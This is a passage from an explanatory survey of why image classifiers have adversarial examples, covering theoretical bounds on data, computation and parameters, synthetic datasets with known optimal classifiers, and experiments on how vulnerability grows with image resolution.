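| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

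For VegSeed, the side of the equivalent cube falls from 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 × 96. Even at the lower resolution, the average class box fills only about 1 part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷ of the unit cube.

These volumes make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues useless for such images. A class confined to a box of volume V has a density ceiling of at least 1/V, or exp(λn). Let γ = ε²/n be the mean squared change per colour value. Their lower bound on the failure probability is then at most

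1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ))/(2π√(nγ)).

For large n, this bound is positive only if γ is above about λ/π. With λ = 0.8, γ must exceed about 0.25. An attacker can turn any image uniformly grey with a mean squared change of at most 0.25, so the bound applies only when the attacker can erase every image. With λ = 2.91, γ must exceed about 0.93, and its largest possible value is 1. Attacks on trained networks typically succeed at a γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

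### What the box estimate may distort

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the altered copies as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution. A hundred versions of one photograph vary much less than a hundred different photographs, so the boxes may be too small and λ too high. But some rotated or filtered copies may not resemble any real image in the class, which would make the boxes too large.

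A box also has corners that contain no images, so the smallest set that holds a class could be far smaller than its box. This makes the estimate of λ too low, which the researchers acknowledge by calling it conservative.

The increase with resolution is partly an artefact. When there are barely more images than dimensions, some directions show almost no variation in the sample by chance. For 30,000 independent images, a standard formula for random matrices implies this adds about 0.4 to λ at 96 × 96 pixels, but only 0.03 at 32 × 32. The increase for VegSeed is much larger, at 2.11, but its images are copies of the same 300 photographs and so are not independent, which may make the artefact larger too.

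None of this could make the Shafahi bound informative at the distortions that attacks need. At γ = 10⁻⁴ and 32 × 32 pixels, that would require λ to be below about 0.0007, which is less than a thousandth of the estimate for VegSeed.

Inferring from λ that robust classifiers exist is harder, because the exponents depend on the space used for comparison. The 2023 localisation theorem is stated for data in a ball, but these images lie in a cube. The cube fills only about exp(−0.73n) of the volume of the smallest ball around it, so by that standard even data spread evenly over the cube would be localised.

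The classes also share much of their localisation. In ResynthDB at 32 × 32 pixels, λ is 1.28 for an average class and 1.17 for all ten together, so the sides of a class's box are on average only about 10% shorter than those of the box around the whole dataset. Over 3,072 dimensions, the class's box has a volume about 10¹⁴⁷ times smaller, but boxes of this size can still overlap almost everywhere near their centres. Strong localisation depends on the distances between classes, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this condition generally intractable to check for real images.

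## 2018 to 2026: why training misses robust classifiers that exist

On the concentric spheres, classifying by norm gives zero robust error, yet a quadratic network that started at a perfect solution acquired adversarial examples during training. No impossibility theorem explains a failure like this. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, lists four possible reasons why all known methods produce vulnerable classifiers:

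1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. Limited data would be enough, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

If the classes lie more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists, which leaves data, computation and the algorithm.

### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two normally distributed classes with means θ and −θ and standard deviation σ in each of d features. An attacker may change every feature by up to ε. They proved that when θ has length √d and σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough to reach an ordinary error of 1%, but reaching a low robust error takes on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

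For example, let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, and draw each feature's mean from a standard normal distribution. The classes overlap so little that the labels are deterministic for practical purposes. A learner who sees one example can label new inputs by whether they point in roughly the same direction as that example, and will be wrong on less than 0.01% of them. Now let ε = 1, a fifth of each feature's standard deviation. By Bhagoji and colleagues' formula for normal classes, someone who knew θ could build a classifier with a robust error below 1 in 100 trillion. But no algorithm given only one example can get its expected robust error below 49.8%. Averaging 200 examples brings the robust error down to about 0.2%.

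In the proof, the attacker has the same training examples as the learner. From n examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector z whose entries have typical size √(n/(σ² + n)), which is about 0.2 for one example here. If no entry is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every input of one class and add it to every input of the other. To anyone who knows only the training examples, the two attacked classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier learned from those examples is wrong half the time on average. The attacker can do this without knowing which algorithm the learner used.

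The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1, and each class favours one of two opposite corners of a cube. An attacker who changes each feature by less than 1 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 therefore removes the attack, and one example is again enough. Linear classifiers, which cannot round, still need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. On MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images that networks needed to become robust. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

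Schmidt and colleagues also found signs of a data shortage in experiments on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on attacked images learned to classify the training images correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. More data also seems to help the leading network on RobustBench, which was trained with extra synthetic images. But synthetic images contain only what their generator learned from real ones, so part of the gain may come from using the same information better.

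Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn argue that data alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. Suppose one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate classifiers has zero robust error. A candidate with robust error above 1% has a probability of at most 0.99ⁿ of making no robust errors on n random examples. With about 70,000 examples, there is at least a two-in-three chance that every candidate with no robust errors on them has robust error of at most 1%. In general, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They extend the argument to infinite families of data distributions, including those that neural generators produce. For the normal classes above, it gives a number of examples proportional to d. However, the learner has to check every candidate.

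### Too much computation

The same paper constructs a task for which no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find a robust classifier. These algorithms use the data only through averages, such as the average gradient of a loss. Most standard training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, can work this way.

The task starts with a normal distribution in d dimensions and a few randomly chosen directions. Along those directions, the normal distribution is replaced by two well-separated classes whose low-order moments match those of a normal distribution. Anyone who knows the directions can separate the classes robustly, but an algorithm that doesn't know them needs exponentially many queries to find them, even if each answer is exponentially precise. An accurate linear classifier is also easy to learn, but small perturbations defeat it.

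Nearest-neighbour classification is not a statistical-query method, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The researchers expect it to fail too, because an input's distances to the two classes have very similar distributions.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues strengthened the result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). In their task, a classifier exists that tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the inputs, but finding a robust classifier efficiently would break a standard cryptographic assumption. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) also describes an exponential gap in running time between ordinary and robust learning, whereas the gap in sample size that Schmidt and colleagues proved is only polynomial.

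These tasks show that computation can be the obstacle, but their designers chose the data to make learning hard. Nobody has shown that learning to classify photographs robustly is hard for the same reason.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) showed that for normally distributed inputs, requiring robustness adds little to the running time of learning. The paper considers all classifiers for which, at every r, an input lies within r of the decision boundary with probability at most Kr. Its algorithm finds a classifier whose ordinary error is within η of the best in this class, and whose answer changes within distance r of an input with probability of order Kr. If Kr is at most of order η, the running time is roughly d^(K²/η²). Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, this matches the known lower bound for statistical-query methods that learn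 without requiring robustness.

An older method fits a polynomial to the labels and uses its sign as the classifier. It reaches the same accuracy but may be fragile. For example, the sign of a product of 100 coordinates is a polynomial classifier, and about 98% of normally distributed inputs lie within 0.05 of its boundary, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the centre.

Checking a polynomial's highest and lowest values within r of every input would be too slow. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a), where the extra variable a stands for a radius. Q(x, 0) approximates the label, and the fit penalizes any place where Q changes faster with x than it rises with a. Where this doesn't happen, moving from a nearby point x + z to x while raising a from 0 to r cannot lower Q, so Q(x, r) is at least as large as Q(x + z, 0) for every z of length up to r. Q(x, −r) is a lower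 bound for the same reason. Keeping these two bounds close for most inputs keeps the classifier robust.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because normally distributed inputs have no gap where a robust boundary could be hidden. The algorithm is also far too slow for images, because the exponent in its running time is about 100 when K = 1 and η = 0.1, even without the logarithmic factors.

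### Data with a known robust classifier

Nobody can calculate the most accurate classifier for real photographs, so when a classifier isn't robust, it is hard to tell whether the data or the training is at fault. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) created realistic images for which they could calculate it. They fitted a separate statistical model to each of two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and drew new images from the two models. Each model is a mixture of normal distributions, each spread along a low-dimensional plane with a little noise around it. The most accurate classifier picks the class whose model gives the image the higher density.

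They proved that if the noise is very small and the same everywhere, this classifier withstands almost every perturbation shorter than half the distance between the two classes' planes. This limit is the 2ε threshold again, and it doesn't depend on the dimension.

The most accurate classifier can be fragile even when a much more robust one exists. This can happen when one class is much thinner than the other in some direction. Suppose two equally likely classes are normally distributed with mean 0, one with standard deviation 0.01 and the other with standard deviation 1. The most accurate classifier switches labels about 0.03 from the centre, where the densities are equal, so a shift of 0.06 can change the label of almost any input from the narrow class. At ε = 0.1, its robust error is about 55%, compared with about 9% for a classifier that assigns everything within 0.13 of the centre to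 the narrow class.

Richardson and Weiss made 15 datasets with equal noise, 12 of faces and 3 of digits, and trained several classifiers on each, including support vector machines (SVMs), which look for a boundary that separates the training examples by a wide margin. A linear SVM uses a flat boundary, while an RBF SVM compares each input with stored training examples, using a similarity score that falls with distance. The table gives the average Euclidean length of a successful attack.

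| Task | Most accurate classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

In the face images, changes shorter than 1.5 are almost invisible, while changes of about 3 are easy to see. The convolutional network was more fragile than the most accurate classifier on all 15 datasets, although its ordinary accuracy was between 98% and 100%. Making the network wider or deeper, or using up to a million training images, did not significantly improve its robustness. A shortage of examples does not explain this fragility well, at least for these data, because the RBF SVM became much more robust with the same training set.

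This robustness came with lower accuracy on most of the face datasets, where the RBF SVM scored between 86% and 96%. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, fooling it again took larger perturbations than fooling the convolutional network, but its accuracy was 7% lower on average. Its robustness also depends on how quickly the similarity score falls with distance. Richardson and Weiss chose the fastest fall that kept accuracy high, and noted that a very slow fall makes the classifier behave like a linear SVM. *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* (2022) reports that invisible changes fooled RBF SVMs on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, perhaps because of a different setting.

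The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary training can miss a robust classifier on image-like data. The synthetic images are blurrier than photographs, but networks trained on them were only about 5 percentage points less accurate on real faces than networks trained on real images. But real classes may have unequal noise, in which case the most accurate classifier might also be fragile.

### Why random noise doesn't expose the problem

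Random noise can miss a network's errors even when they are this close to its training images. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found successful attacks for about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, up to five times as large as the attack. In a typical pair of classes, these changed the network's answer for only 2.6% of the vulnerable images.

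A random perturbation spreads its length over all 3,072 dimensions. If it is five times as long as the attack, its component in the direction of the attack is typically about 5/√3,072, or 9%, of the attack's length. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. The measured success rate is higher, so either the boundaries curve or the attack did not find the nearest errors.

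Adding random noise to the training images barely reduced vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy. Adversarial training works better because it searches for the harmful directions.

### Networks before training

A network can have adversarial examples even before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved this for networks with random weights, using concentration of measure on the set of rotations.

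The input x consists of d numbers at each of several positions, and the network's answer is the sign of its output. In the simplest version, d is even, and reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. The first layer's weights are random and have no preferred direction, so rotating the d numbers at every position in the same way doesn't change the distribution of outputs. For a fixed network, at least half of all rotations of x give an output of zero or above, and at least half give zero or below. Enlarging either set slightly is enough to cover nearly all rotations, so nearly every rotated copy of x is close to one with the opposite answer. Because the weights have no preferred direction, x itself is very likely to be close to one too.

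With s for the norm of x, the probability that no input within distance t has a different answer is at most

2·exp(−(d − 2)t²/(32s²)),

unless the output at x is exactly zero. (For many inputs with several positions, a smaller value of s is enough.) A second theorem gives a similar result for networks with ReLU units and a fixed number of layers.

A fully connected network treats the whole image as one position, so d is the number of values in the image. With d = 3,072, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that a change of at most 24% of the image's norm switches the answer. With d = 150,528, the bound on the change falls to 3.4%. An ordinary convolutional network takes only three colour values at each pixel, so d is 3 and the bound is useless. If the first layer instead takes separate blocks of 16 × 16 colour pixels, d is 768 and the bound is 47% of the norm.

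The proof works for any input and makes no assumption about the classes, so a wide gap between them does not protect an untrained network from adversarial examples. But training changes the weights and can give them preferred directions, so the theorem doesn't apply to trained networks. Daniely cites separate proofs that adversarial examples exist in some trained two-layer networks.

### Too few parameters

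A network may also be too small to fit its training data robustly. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions better than any network of its type can fit new data. Under the paper's assumptions, the average distance is then at most of order √(p/(nd)) when d is large. To keep that distance from shrinking as n or d grows, the network needs about nd parameters, or roughly 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. If the images vary in only 30 independent ways, d is 30 and 1.5 million parameters could be enough.

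In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances to the boundary. But the theorem assumes that the inputs are concentrated and that even the best network of the given type makes errors on new data, so it describes how many parameters a network needs to robustly memorize labels it cannot predict. When labels are deterministic and the type of classifier is suitable, a few parameters can be enough. The norm rule for the concentric spheres has only one, however many points the training set contains.

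### Vulnerability at higher resolution

In experiments with shrunken photographs, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for each combination of three datasets, four resolutions, four architectures and four training or defence methods: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two that clean up the image before classifying it. For each dataset and resolution, the table gives the mean squared change per colour value needed to attack the most robust network with a 90% success rate. The last two columns convert this into a typical change per colour value.

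| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Typical change, 64 × 64 | Typical change, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed (vegetable seeds) | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 |
| Food-30 (dishes) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 |
| ResynthDB (AI-generated images) | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2/255 | 0.5/255 |

On Food-30, the required distortion fell with every increase in resolution for all 16 combinations of architecture and method. At 64 × 64 pixels, adversarial training raised the required distortion for ResNet-50 by a factor of 23, while going from the lowest resolution to the highest lowered it for the best networks by a factor of less than 6.

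The number of values a network receives cannot be the whole cause. One of the four architectures resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, so it always processes the same number of values. With ordinary training, the distortion needed to fool it on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5 from the lowest image resolution to the highest.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high dimension is a fundamental factor in vulnerability, but they leave open whether the cause is the data's geometry or the networks' architecture. Their localisation measurements show that the 2018 bound for classes on a cube does not apply to these images.

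A shortage of data could produce the same trend. Every resolution had the same number of training images, but the number of values per image grew 39-fold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400. For the normally distributed classes that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the dimension. Repeating the experiment with more images at the higher resolutions would help separate the two effects.
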